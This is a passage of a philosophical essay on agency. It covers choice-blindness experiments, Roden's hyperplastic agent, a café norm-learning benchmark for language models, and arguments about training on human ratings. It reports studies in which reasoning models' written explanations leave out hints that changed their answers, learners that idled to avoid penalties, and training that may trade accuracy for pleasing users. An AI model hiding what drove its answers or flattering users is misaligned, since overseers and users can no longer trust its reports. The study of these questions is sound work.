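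Most of the others explained a choice they hadn't made. Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between these explanations and explanations of real choices. Some participants mentioned features that only the wrong face had, so someone who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Others gave a reason that fitted only the original face, such as a smile when the woman in the substituted photograph was solemn, so they had retained some trace of the real choice. Many explanations were too general to classify because they mentioned features that every face has, such as a nose.

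The effect extends beyond faces. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports a similar experiment in which people chose between two jams or two teas and then unknowingly sampled the one they had rejected. They noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presents this method as a way to resume Nisbett and Wilson's work, which people often cited but no research programme was continuing.

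Petter Johansson told BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. They may, however, have taken "Why did you choose her?" to mean "What do you like about her?" and answered by looking at the photograph in their hands. Their answers could then be honest descriptions of what they now liked, though still false as accounts of the choice. The stakes were also low, and people would presumably notice a swap in a more important choice, such as which house to buy.

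Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of their results, in which people normally make up their reasons and truthful reports are what need explaining. The experiment doesn't establish this. Participants gave similar explanations for real and false choices, but an explanation based on memory can sound like one based on guesswork.

### Models' accounts of their own reasoning

Language models also explain their answers, and researchers can sometimes compare these explanations with what happens inside the model. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a study of models that write out their reasoning before answering. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer,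 they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so newer ones may differ.

This is similar to what happened with the stockings. Something influences the answer, but the explanation leaves it out and gives more respectable reasons instead.

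Another 2025 study from Anthropic, led by Jack Lindsey, traced how a small model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum, while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described adding the units and carrying the one, the method children learn at school. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory well, because the model gave a plausible general account of how sums are done, which it had presumably learned from people's descriptions of how they add.

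Lindsey later tested introspection by changing a model's internal activity. He recorded the pattern of activity that went with a particular concept, added it while the model was doing something unrelated, and asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, noticed and named the concept about one time in five. According to *Asymmetric Communication*, he concluded that models have a limited, functional form of introspective awareness that is highly unreliable and depends on context.

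One of Lindsey's tests resembles the card trick. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually answered that it had not. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for bread to the model's earlier activity, the model tended to answer that it had, and sometimes made up a reason. So its answer seems to have depended partly on its earlier internal states, not just on the text. Most people, by contrast, accepted the wrong face, but the comparison is rough because a stray "bread" is much more conspicuous than an unfamiliar face.

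*Asymmetric Communication* lists other evidence of this kind. Models can to some extent estimate what they know and predict how they would behave. They can often describe a tendency that training has given them. They can sometimes recognise text they wrote earlier, but this depends on how researchers word the question.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this is introspection. Some require a report to be caused by the state it describes, others require access that an outsider doesn't have, and others accept a reliable self-description. The students who read about the messy crib would have failed the second standard, because people who had never seen that description made much the same claims about its effect.

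### A standard that people fail

We can't rule out a language model as an agent just because it doesn't know why it does what it does. The same standard would rule out the woman who chose the stockings on the right, and nobody doubts that she acted.

Inaccurate self-reports can still be a reason not to rely on what a system says about itself. A hospital that uses a model to read scans should want to know whether the model's stated reasons are the real ones, just as it should with its doctors. The two may need different checks, since we know more about how people deceive themselves. But how far to trust an explanation is a separate question from whether its source is an agent.

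A defender of the discourse requirement can also say that it doesn't depend on people reporting their reasons accurately. In *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, the philosopher Victoria McGeer argues that people's authority about their own minds comes from their ability to shape what they think and do, rather than from observing themselves especially well. If a man says he has forgiven his brother and then refuses to sit next to him, others can object, and he can respond by moving his chair, apologising or admitting that he is still angry. On her view, he keeps his authority by making his words and actions match, even if what he said was false at the time.

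McGeer borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Richard Moran to show that accuracy isn't enough either. In it, a woman perceives everything in her own mind perfectly but can't affect any of it. She can watch her anger rise and fall, for example, but can't change it. She would know herself perfectly, yet something would be badly wrong with her as an agent.

This is a better standard than accuracy, because ordinary people can meet it. It applies most directly to accountable agency, which depends on answering other people's objections. Whether language models can meet it depends on whether anything they say binds them. *Asymmetric Communication* argues that tests of self-knowledge could never establish this, because being bound is a position within a practice of mutual assessment, not an ability. If that is right, it would be unfair to cite models' poor introspection against them,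 since excellent introspection wouldn't count in their favour.

The experiments therefore help Roden less than they might seem to. They show that people are often wrong about what caused a particular choice, whereas premise 2 is about what giving reasons is. The shoppers apparently understood that well, and this was partly why they were wrong about their own choices. They cited the quality of the stockings and dismissed the position because quality is a good reason for preferring a pair and position isn't.

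### Knowing the rules of chess

This suggests a strong reply to Roden. A chess player knows that bishops move diagonally. Without knowing any neurology, she can infer that anyone who plays chess, including a computer or an alien, must move them that way. If "the nature of the practice" in premise 3 means the mechanisms that make the practice possible, the premise is false, because one can know what a practice requires without knowing how anyone does it.

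McDowell similarly distinguishes enabling explanations, which describe the machinery that lets a creature think or act, from constitutive explanations, which explain what thinking or acting is. The signals that travel from a frog's eye to its brain help to explain how the frog can see a fly, but they don't explain what it is for the frog to see one. On this view, discoveries about brains or computer chips don't settle what thinking or acting is, and philosophers don't need to know how the machinery works to answer that question.

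Roden can reply that chess is a poor model for agency because people stipulated its rules, so nobody could discover that bishops had really moved like rooks all along. People learned the word "agent" without a stipulated definition, by applying it to each other and to animals. They may be mistaken about what these cases have in common, just as people who had seen many whales once thought they were fish.

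A defender might answer that discourse is more like chess than like whales, because people made it and it exists only as long as they keep treating some moves as correct. Its participants therefore can't be entirely unaware of how it works. That is true, but English grammar is also a human practice, and its speakers are much better at judging examples than at stating the general rules. Reflection on discourse probably gives us similarly uneven knowledge.

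Knowing English grammar completely wouldn't tell anyone what other languages are like. A speaker can be certain that English needs the word "the" and wrong to infer that Russian needs an equivalent. Similarly, the chess player knows what anyone must do to play chess, but not what games in general require. A philosopher who understood discourse perfectly would know what every speaker must be able to do. To reach the discourse requirement, she would still have to show that every agent is a speaker, and the comparison with chess doesn't help her show that.

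This criticism of the requirement is stronger than the argument from opacity because it applies even if people understand their own practices. McDowell's distinction doesn't remove the difficulty either. It correctly separates the question of what agency is from questions about machinery, but a philosopher can still answer the first question from too few examples.

### Whether evidence can change the answer

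Roden's *Evan Thompson on Dark Phenomena* discusses the British philosopher Michael Wheeler, who also separates constitutive from enabling conditions but allows evidence to affect both. Wheeler takes from Martin Heidegger the idea that human agents always find themselves in a world their culture has already made intelligible. Science can then investigate which cultural forms do this and how they vary from place to place. Roden thinks Wheeler should go further, because if philosophy and science are continuous, as Wheeler believes, any claim could in principle be revised, including the claim that every serious agent needs a culture.

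This works against Wheeler because he accepts the premise about continuity. McDowell doesn't, and he could insist that no fact about brains will ever show what a belief is. But we also have evidence from behavior. When a chimpanzee abandons a box after seeing a stone that could have made the noise, we learn what a creature without language can do. This challenges Davidson's constitutive claim that belief requires language.

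Evan Thompson, whose review prompted Roden's article, objects that reflection on experience can supply new concepts for understanding nature as well as data for scientists. Roden agrees. He denies only that reflection can give what he calls "future proof" grounds for claims about what experience or agency must always be like. This moderate position leaves philosophers like Brandom plenty to study, and they may well be right about how people reason with one another.

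The argument from opacity also threatens Roden's own views. If people understand agency so poorly, it isn't clear how he can know that an agent is a self-maintaining system, or that posthumans would be agents. Roden largely accepted this in 2018. He asked why a posthuman should have to maintain itself in any sense familiar from biology, and concluded that his theory has no criteria for telling when posthumans have appeared. He then faced a dilemma. If there could be agents that nobody can recognise, it is hard to say what "agent" means when applied to them. If there couldn't be, agents are just whatever creatures like us call agents, and we learn nothing from that about a future without us.

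The case against requiring agents to be able to give and ask for reasons can rest on the cat and the spider, which people recognise as agents of some kind without consulting a theory. People's inability to explain how they recognise this is no reason to distrust their judgment. Similarly, a speaker who hears that "a red big ball" is wrong is usually right, even if every rule she proposes to explain it is mistaken.

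## An agent that can rewrite every part of itself

A spider acts without language, but nobody would call it a serious intelligence. A defender of the discourse requirement could concede that a spider is an agent and still hold that any agent as capable as a human being must have beliefs and exchange reasons for them. Roden challenges this in *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability* by imagining a hyperplastic agent, which can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of its structure and still be both an agent and hyperplastic. Suppose such an agent has unpleasant memories that come back whenever it tastes milk. A person might need hours of therapy to get rid of them, but the hyperplastic agent finds the pathways that connect the taste with the memories and disconnects them.

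The agent need not be a living thing. Roden took the idea from Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), an essay on how goal-seeking machines would tend to behave. Roden argues that a hyperplastic agent would have no use for the concepts of belief and desire, and that people could not understand it in those terms either.

### Why it could not predict its own beliefs

The argument starts from anomalous monism, Davidson's theory of how minds relate to bodies. On this theory, every mental event is also a physical event, but no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones. Suppose Helen sees blood in the kitchen and comes to believe that someone has murdered Justin. Seeing the blood caused her belief, and Davidson thinks that whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers them both. But the law covers them as physical changes, so it would not contain terms like "belief"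 or "murder".

Davidson's reason is that we decide what someone believes by making sense of everything else she says and does. If Helen fetches a mop and complains that Justin never cleans up after cutting meat, we conclude that she didn't think he was dead. This evidence changes our account of what she believed when she saw the blood, but not the physical description of what happened in her brain. So no formula could pair the two descriptions once and for all.

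Applied to the hyperplastic agent, Roden's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Each of the agent's beliefs and desires is some physical state of the agent.
2. So for any belief or desire, the agent can make some physical change that would remove it.
3. No laws connect physical changes with changes in belief or desire, so the agent cannot work out from a planned change what it will believe or want afterwards.
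4. Its experience of past changes is no help, because it may since have altered the design that it learned about.

So the agent cannot use talk of belief and desire to plan changes to itself or to predict what it will do.

Most people can assume that they will keep believing that Lima is the capital of Peru unless they find evidence against it. A hyperplastic agent could not assume this, because its next change to itself might delete the belief regardless of the evidence. It would have the same trouble predicting other hyperplastic agents, and so would we. Davidson thought we understand a complete stranger by assuming that most of her beliefs are true and reasonable, but this does not help with something whose beliefs we cannot track. Hyperplastic agents would need a quite different vocabulary to understand themselves or one another.

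Philosophers who deny that psychology reduces to physics usually do so to protect talk of beliefs from brain science. Roden argues that this irreducibility would make such talk useless to some of our possible descendants, even if none of it were false.

He supposes that a hyperplastic agent would have an "Agenda", a list of what its changes should achieve, which would include staying alive and staying hyperplastic. Since it could not foresee psychological results, it would have to write the Agenda in terms it could check against its physical make-up. This fits badly with the story about milk, in which the agent removes an unpleasant memory. That is a psychological goal, and to find the right pathways, the agent must know which ones carry the memory. If the argument is right, the agent could not reliably do this.

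### How much it could still predict

Davidson accepts that there are general statements linking the mental and the physical, and denies only that anyone could turn them into strict laws. An anaesthetist, for example, can predict without a strict law connecting drugs with minds that a certain dose will put her patient to sleep, and that he will know his own name when he wakes up.

Roden's premise, which he calls modest in his 2018 article, is that mental life depends on the body's physical state but can't be reduced to it or inferred from it. Those last two claims are very different. The claim that the mental can't be reduced to the physical is modest, but it leaves room for inferences like the anaesthetist's. Roden's conclusion would follow if nobody could infer anything mental from anything physical, but anaesthetists routinely make such inferences.

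Roden replies that rough generalisations work for people because their basic design stays much the same, whereas a hyperplastic agent is "protean". His conclusion therefore depends on how much the agent changes as well as on the absence of laws. An agent that can change any part of itself may still change only a few parts at a time. If it altered one pathway at a time, it could learn what such alterations do. It would be as unpredictable as Roden says only if it changed so much and so often that nothing it learned stayed true for long.

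The agent could also find out what it was going to believe without any laws about beliefs. It could build an altered copy of itself and watch it, or use physics to calculate how the copy would move and what sounds it would make. It could then interpret the copy as Davidson says we interpret a stranger. If the copy answers "Lima" when asked for the capital of Peru, and goes to Lima when it has business with the Peruvian government, it still believes that Lima is the capital. Roden could say that an agent able to calculate all the copy's movements no longer needs to know its beliefs. But those calculations would be enormously long, and an agent with limited time would have a use for "it believes that Lima is the capital", which sums up a great many of them.

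An agent with a project also has a reason to keep some things fixed, since nobody can finish a bridge if they keep changing the plans. Omohundro argues that self-improving systems will tend to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, which rank outcomes by giving each one a number. If so, being able to rewrite itself would make an agent's aims clearer, which is almost the opposite of what Roden concludes. Roden could answer that a utility function need not involve anything psychological, and might rank outcomes by how much energy the agent has stored. But people who saw the agent do whatever increased its stored energy would soon say that it wanted energy, and they would predict its behavior fairly well.

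### Whether there could be such an agent

Being able to describe a hyperplastic agent doesn't show that one is possible. We can imagine in detail a mathematician announcing the largest prime number, even though Euclid proved that there isn't one.

Its definition also has a problem. The mechanism that makes the changes is itself one of the agent's parts, and some small change to it would stop it working. An agent that made that change would no longer be hyperplastic. A more careful definition would say that the agent can alter every part in some ways but not in all. It might, for example, rebuild the mechanism piece by piece while a spare took over. Such an agent may well be possible, but it would have to avoid changes that would end its ability to alter itself, so something about it would stay constant.

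Roden is mainly interested in whether anything can approach full hyperplasticity. But an agent could come close to it and still be easy to interpret. If it could rewrite nine-tenths of itself but its aims were in the tenth it couldn't change, people could predict its behavior from those aims. Roden also stipulates in his definition that a hyperplastic agent remains an agent through all its changes, which his rationalist opponents would dispute.

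### What self-revision requires

The philosophers Ray Brassier, Reza Negarestani and Peter Wolfendale share Roden's interest in minds unlike ours, but they think any such mind would have to answer to norms. Wolfendale, in *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens*, calls this position rationalist inhumanism. He thinks reason could operate in "entirely alien somatic forms", so he doesn't object to the hyperplastic agent's strange body.

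The rationalists object that an agent that revises itself needs a standard that its revisions can fail to meet. Suppose the agent considers several ways of removing its memories about milk. One would also make it forget how to eat, and another would make it afraid of anything white. To choose between them, it has to count some results as better than others. If it counted every result as an improvement just because it had happened, it could never make a mistake, and its changes, however fine, would be like those rust makes to a gate. Moynihan (2019), in *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist*, finds the idea of such a standard in Negarestani's *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), where all intelligence involves "making something better".

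This is a good argument, and Roden's own description supports it, because an Agenda is a standard. It also partly supports the bounded view, since we seem to have learned something by reflection about every agent that revises itself, including agents nobody has met. But even a bacterium has a standard it can fail to meet, so to support the discourse requirement, the rationalists must also show that a self-revising agent's standards have to be public or linguistic.

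In *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (Triple Ampersand, 2025), Negarestani accuses the British philosopher Nick Land of treating whatever survives as deserving to survive, and argues that winning proves nothing. He says a creature that can revise itself can produce better errors as easily as better truths, so it needs public checks such as counterargument, replication and "the live possibility of being shown wrong".

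This problem is acute for the hyperplastic agent because it can rewrite its standard, its memory of the standard and the part that checks whether it has met the standard. A woman who changed the rules of her diet to allow whatever she had just eaten would never break it. Her friends could still object, though, and she couldn't change their objections the way she changed her rules.

But an agent's friends are only one of the things outside it that it can't edit. Suppose the agent changes the way it walks to reach a charging point on less power. If its battery runs out halfway, the change has failed, even if the agent has altered its gauge to read "full" and nobody is there to see. Negarestani would say that this measures success, which differs from correctness as persuading an audience differs from proving a theorem. He is right about theorems, but an agent can pursue an end and fail without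 being able to ask whether the end was worth pursuing. Public standards wouldn't be safe from rewriting either, since a community of hyperplastic agents could alter all its members so that they agreed.

*Promethean and Posthuman Freedom*, by Roden, explains Brassier's view that a system determines itself when it can represent and modify the rules it follows, which it can do only by putting them into words. Wolfendale gives a better reason for bringing in language. He says that a plant's roots find water without representing the soil. Many animals do more, combining information from different senses into a single model of their surroundings, and an animal whose model includes itself can choose between ways of behaving. But evolution has fitted such models to a limited range of problems. For example, people have a practical feel for weight that works only in the Earth's gravity. The concept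 of mass, which physicists define by its relation to force and acceleration, lets people work out what would happen elsewhere. Wolfendale thinks language makes this possible because nothing limits in advance what may follow from a sentence. People can therefore state the assumptions built into their habits and change them selectively.

If he is right, an agent that can alter any part of itself needs some way to describe any part and work out the effects of altering it. The more flexible the agent is, the more it needs something as general as language. This is the rationalists' best point against Roden, but an agent can use a general notation without conversing with anyone. An engineer working alone can draw up plans and correct faults in them, and a machine might describe itself in a code that nobody else reads. Wolfendale would reply that even a private code gets its meaning from shared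 norms of inference. Negarestani makes a related claim in *The Labor of the Inhuman I* (2014), where he distinguishes sapient creatures from merely sentient ones by their "discursive intentionality". Both replies rely on the tradition of Sellars and Brandom, so the problem of the ticket-taker applies to them too.

Roden's own reply to Brassier uses the example of jazz. A pianist learns that certain chords usually lead to others, but Roden thinks this gives her expectations to satisfy or upset, not norms to obey. He quotes David Huron, who studied an old rule that a composer should follow a large leap in a melody with a step in the opposite direction. Huron concluded from the statistics that composers who followed the rule on purpose must have broken it on purpose about equally often. Melodies often turn back after a leap because the leap has taken them near the top or bottom of their range.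 Listeners nevertheless seem to expect the step back, and they are right about 70% of the time.

An improviser also can't take back a note or know exactly what she will play next, so Roden uses her as a model for agents whose circumstances change quickly. The example is good evidence against requiring explicit rules. But a pianist can know that her solo was dull even if she can't say what was wrong with it, so she still has a standard.

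### Agents that nobody could recognise

Roden presents his dilemma about unrecognisable agents as a conversation between Scylla and Charybdis, two monsters from the *Odyssey*. Scylla holds that hyperplastics would be agents, so the concept of an agent covers some things we can't apply it to. Charybdis thinks it absurd that a concept could cover things it doesn't apply to. If she is right, hyperplastics are not agents, and "agent" just means whatever we call an agent.

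In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), Davidson argued much as Charybdis does. He concluded that if we could translate nothing, we would have no reason to think that anyone was speaking. Some philosophers had suggested that there could be languages nobody could translate into ours. But to recognise a noise as an assertion, we need some idea of what the speaker takes to be true, and then we have already begun to translate it. We can make sense of failing to translate part of a language only because we have understood much of the rest.

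One could object that a cat's owner is talking when she makes a telephone call, even though the cat will never understand her, and that some future speakers may be as far beyond us. Davidson could answer that the owner's friends understand her, so someone can interpret her language. On Roden's account, hyperplastics could not interpret even one another in terms of beliefs. Davidson would conclude that they have no beliefs and therefore, given his theory of action, that they never act. Roden starts from Davidson's theory of mind, but he can't also accept that theory of action, because on his account the hyperplastic has to be a minimal agent, with ends but no definite beliefs.

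We might then still be able to recognise such an agent. Naturalists knew that spiders hunt long before anyone asked what spiders believe. Suppose a machine rebuilt itself completely every day, but always collected fuel, got past any obstacles people put in its way and repaired the tools it used for rebuilding. We might never find out what it believed, but we would have good reason to think it was pursuing something. Roden points out that a hyperplastic agent might have no fixed boundary or temperature to preserve. But it would still have to preserve its ability to change itself, and a patient observer might notice that.

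If the thing had no ends at all, it would be hard to see what Scylla meant by calling it an agent. A dinosaur that left no fossils was still a dinosaur, even though nobody will ever find it, because it descended from the same ancestors as the others. Scylla might compare the thing to that dinosaur, but nothing like shared descent would make something without ends an agent.

Charybdis also goes too far. Astronomers decided what the word "planet" means without deciding how many planets there are. Similarly, the word "agent" may be true of things no human will ever meet. In some very strange cases, our use of the word may not settle whether it applies. We would then have to decide whether to extend it to them, and neither decision would be a discovery about a hidden agent.

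### Machines with unfamiliar insides

No existing system is hyperplastic. Software can help to write and train its own replacement, but it can't make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of itself and be sure of still working afterwards. Roden's argument therefore gives no reason to think that present machines are impossible to interpret. The hyperplastic agent was hard to interpret because it could keep changing, not because its inner workings were strange. People understood one another for thousands of years without knowing what the brain does, and a chess player can see that a program is trying to trap her queen without knowing how it works. The hyperplastic example also doesn't show that any present machine is an agent, since a machine can be hard to understand without having goals of its own.

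The example does give us a reason to be careful when a machine changes. Suppose a company watches a delivery robot for a month, finds that it always gives way to pedestrians, and then retrains it to use less battery power. Retraining may have unintentionally changed how the robot treats pedestrians. If Davidson is right, the engineers have no strict law from which to work out what the robot now aims to do, so they have to test it again.

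## Learning agents tested on unwritten rules

A program steers a figure around a grid laid out like a café. The figure can move up, down, left or right, or wait. The program earns ten points when the figure reaches its first goal, such as the counter, and ten more when it leaves by the door. It loses a tenth of a point for every step. The program can register where its goal lies, but it begins by moving the figure more or less at random. After a million steps of practice, it reaches both goals in every test. Computer scientists call the program a reinforcement learner because it adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. They also routinely call it an agent, although it never says anything.

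*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the café to test whether newcomers can learn rules that a community enforces but never states. Most of the newcomers are language models, with the silent learner included for comparison. But if the silent learner is an agent, it matters more to the discourse requirement than the models do, because it pursues its goals without language.

### Whose ends the learner pursues

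Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, defends the computer scientists' usage. He compares reinforcement learners with programs that learn from examples labelled with the right answers, such as one that learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. Both kinds learn to respond differently to different inputs, which is enough for agency by the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria. Butlin thinks only the reinforcement learner is an agent, because only it makes use of how its outputs affect its later inputs. The café program accepts a small loss at each step because the steps bring it closer to the counter. The photograph sorter would gain nothing by accepting a loss, since its answer doesn't change which photograph comes next.

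Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that we may reasonably say some reinforcement learners act for reasons. These learners have a model of their surroundings and use it to search ahead. One of them could work out that the left-hand aisle leads to the counter and go left for that reason. The café program can't, because it has learned only how much each move is worth in each situation.

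In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung doubts that searching ahead is enough. He describes agency along five dimensions, so one system can be more of an agent than another in some respects and less in others. The last column of this table applies his account to the café program.

| Dimension | What it requires | The café program |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in many situations; at a higher level, comparing the values of possible outcomes | It seeks rewarded states, but by habit |
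| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt, and learning instead of relying on built-in knowledge | It starts its own moves and learns which ones pay |
| Efficacy | Changing the world without someone else's help | Low, because its café is virtual |
| Planning | Having learned that one thing is useful for getting another | Minimal |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | None, on Dung's account |

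Dung counts searching ahead as a high level of goal-directedness. He thinks intentionality requires beliefs, and probably also the ability to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them. This is close to the discourse requirement, except that a creature might reflect in private. He leaves open whether a system could have reasons of its own in some simpler way. Either way, the café program plausibly has minimal agency but probably lacks intentional agency.

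The main objection to the first claim is that the program's ends belong to the people who wrote its rewards. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current systems have genuine agency, partly because these systems work within objectives that people programmed in advance. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) contrasts standard reinforcement learners with children, who set goals for themselves. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) describes an "agent-for", which serves a purpose that matters to somebody else. An estate agent acts for the seller, but she also has ends of her own, such as earning her commission. It is harder to say what ends the café program would have if nobody had given it points.

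The program can't be disqualified as an agent just because its goals came from elsewhere, since a cat didn't choose to enjoy hunting either. Engineers have purposes and evolution doesn't, but shepherds also bred sheepdogs for a purpose, and a sheepdog is still an agent when it runs after a sheep. A better objection is that nothing is at stake for the program, since it only gets a lower number when it fails, whereas a bacterium that fails to find food dies.

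van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, ask for something else. They say that an agent is a system that things can be "up to". It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but it isn't up to a Mars rover whether to explore. What an agent does, and which goals it forms, must reflect what it has learned as an individual. The café program meets half of this condition, because its moves depend on its own history but its rewards never change. Single-celled organisms do worse, since van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think that their reactions depend only on the kind of organism they are. Their standard is therefore too high for minimal agency, if bacteria are minimal agents.

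The program's behaviour also shows that people can choose its rewards without prescribing what it does. Li and colleagues trained other copies, acting as customers in a café, with a penalty of twenty points for breaking a hidden rule and five for bumping into someone. These copies waited on more than half of their steps, and in about a fifth of the tests they did nothing but wait, which nobody had wanted. Li and colleagues suggest that the copies may have been avoiding the penalties.

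Whether the learner is an agent may also depend on where we draw the line around it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference. The learner has ends of its own if we count the rewards as part of it, but somebody else supplies those ends if we count the rewards as part of its surroundings. The choice isn't arbitrary, though. The part of the program that hands out points does so whatever the figure does next, while the rest changes its behaviour to get them, and people mean that second part when they ask whether the learner is an agent.

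### A newcomer in the café

In the full test, the newcomer shares the café with other figures, six to ten in all. Simple planning programs control the others, and each figure wears one of three colours, which mark social groups. A hidden norm applies to everyone. The norm might be that nobody leaves by the bottom door, that people move only on even-numbered turns, that the queue bends to the left, or that people in orange sit in one corner. Li and colleagues wrote 50 such norms and made them arbitrary so that a language model couldn't recall them from its training.

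Any figure can break the norm, but one that does gets a red cross that everyone can see. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm while pursuing its own goals. At least one of the others doesn't know the norm, so there are mistakes to learn from. At each step, a language model also writes down its current guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess. It then takes its final guess into three tests in the same café and three in a new place, such as a bank or a library. Li and colleagues arrange these tests so that the shortest route breaks the norm.

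They report two main scores. Task success gives half a mark for each of the two goals the newcomer reaches. Joint success counts a test only if the newcomer reaches both goals and never breaks the norm, so the newcomer can't succeed by ignoring the norm or by standing still.

| Newcomer | Joint success in the café (%) | Joint success in new places (%) | Task success in the café (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
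| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 55.3 | 51.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44.0 | 40.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 24.0 | 16.7 | 90.3 |
| Silent learner, no penalties | 6.7 | 2.0 | 100.0 |
| Silent learner, with penalties | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 | 99.7 |
| People, best result for each norm | 88.0 | 88.0 | 100.0 |

The silent learner's figures come from the simpler of two designs. The other design did slightly better with penalties, reaching 12.7% joint success in the café. Four smaller language models scored between 0 and 3.3%.

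For the human figure, Li and colleagues kept only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so each norm had about four attempts. They wanted to check that people could solve the tests, so the result doesn't show how far an ordinary person would beat Opus 5.

Once GPT-5.6 Sol was told the norm, it usually obeyed and still finished its task, so its main difficulty without that help was finding out what the norm was. The models' written guesses about the norm suggest why. The guesses improved most after a model's own mistakes, less after it saw others get a red cross, and hardly at all after it saw others behave correctly. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol believed that figures had to keep a certain distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without a penalty, but gave it up only when it got a red cross itself. People, by contrast,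 mostly reported relying on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

These findings about guesses depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's grades for how close each guess was to the norm. Thirty people checked a sample of the grades and agreed with about 70% of them. This is reasonable support for the general pattern, but weaker support for small differences between models.

### Following a rule or copying the crowd

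If everyone else leaves by the left door, a newcomer who follows the crowd will obey a rule about doors without knowing it exists. To test for this kind of copying, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had always succeeded and gave all the other figures an extra habit unrelated to the norm. When the norm was about how to move, for example, the figures all left by the same door, and when it was about doors, seats or zones, they paused after every move. Nobody got a red cross for not sharing the habit.

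GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, which forbade using a particular door. In one case, it seems to have interpreted the others' pauses as a custom of queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door.

The written guesses are better evidence than the success rate, because a newcomer that copied the pauses could still have succeeded. It would have moved more slowly but broken no rule about seats or doors. The test also covers only norms that the model had already mastered, so it shows that the model wasn't merely copying in those cases, but doesn't show what it was doing on the norms it found hard.

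### What the test measures

A newcomer can conform to a standard without noticing that anyone enforces it, or notice the enforcement without holding itself to the standard. Joint success measures only conformity, so the silent learner with penalties conforming in a third of the tests with rules about where people may go doesn't show that it had noticed a rule. A penalty for breaking a norm affects the learner in the same way as a penalty for a collision, so it may not distinguish the norm from a physical obstacle.

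The written guesses come closer to showing that the language models detect what others enforce. But the instructions told the models what a red cross meant and asked them to infer the norm, so they only had to discover which norm it was. Many of their guesses were also too long. When Li and colleagues divided Opus 5's final guesses into separate rules, the norm neither stated nor implied 43% of them. A customer who wrongly believes that she must keep away from the cake display will never be punished for keeping away from it. This is like the ticket-taker, whose conduct also fitted a rule about birthplaces. The café has a definite answer only because Li and colleagues wrote the norm into the program. Brandom has to explain how a community comes to have one norm and not another, which their test takes for granted.

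The test doesn't measure the third ability. A newcomer that held itself to a norm would follow it when nobody was punishing anyone, or object when somebody else broke it, as the three-year-olds did when Max tilted the board. The language models had instructions to comply in the final tests, so their compliance doesn't show what they would do unasked. They also couldn't object, since they could only move or wait.

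Li and colleagues came a little closer with a training experiment, in which they taught a small language model to judge whether another figure's move would break the norm. In this model, at least, judging others by a norm and following it were separate skills. The model's accuracy on new norms from the same families rose from 53.4% to 79.9%, but it still had no joint successes when it entered the café itself. When they also taught it to choose correct moves, its joint success rate reached 13.7%.

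### Sarma's argument about optimisation

Sarma argues that better training could never close this gap. Sarma thinks an agent must be able to stop at certain boundaries because every physical system has limits, so its attention and shortcuts sometimes fail, and something has to detect the failure. If the system detects it by reasoning, it relies on the abilities that may be failing, so it would need a second check on the first, then a third. Sarma concludes that the check must be a direct interruption, like the pain that makes someone pull her hand off a stove.

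This doesn't fully solve the problem, because an alarm that does no reasoning can still fail. For example, a smoke detector with a flat battery will miss a fire.

Sarma then argues that training on human ratings excludes both the boundaries and the alarm. People rank a model's answers, a second network learns from the rankings to give each answer a single score, and further training makes the model produce higher-scoring answers. If accuracy adds 100 points and pleasing the user adds 101, the system will give up accuracy to please the user. It also cannot stop on principle, because stopping is just another option with a score.

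This describes training better than it describes the finished model. When answering a question, the finished model usually calculates which words are likely to come next, without consulting the ratings. Training may have produced a network that weighs accuracy against flattery, or one that reliably stops at certain requests, and we could find out which only by examining the network. Sarma calls the stages of training commitments in the model's architecture, but a process that selects for one quantity needn't produce something that calculates that quantity. Sarma makes the same point about people. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, yet it produced brains whose mechanisms work by their own logic, including some that can override an impulse. We need a further reason to think that training by one measure can't do the same.

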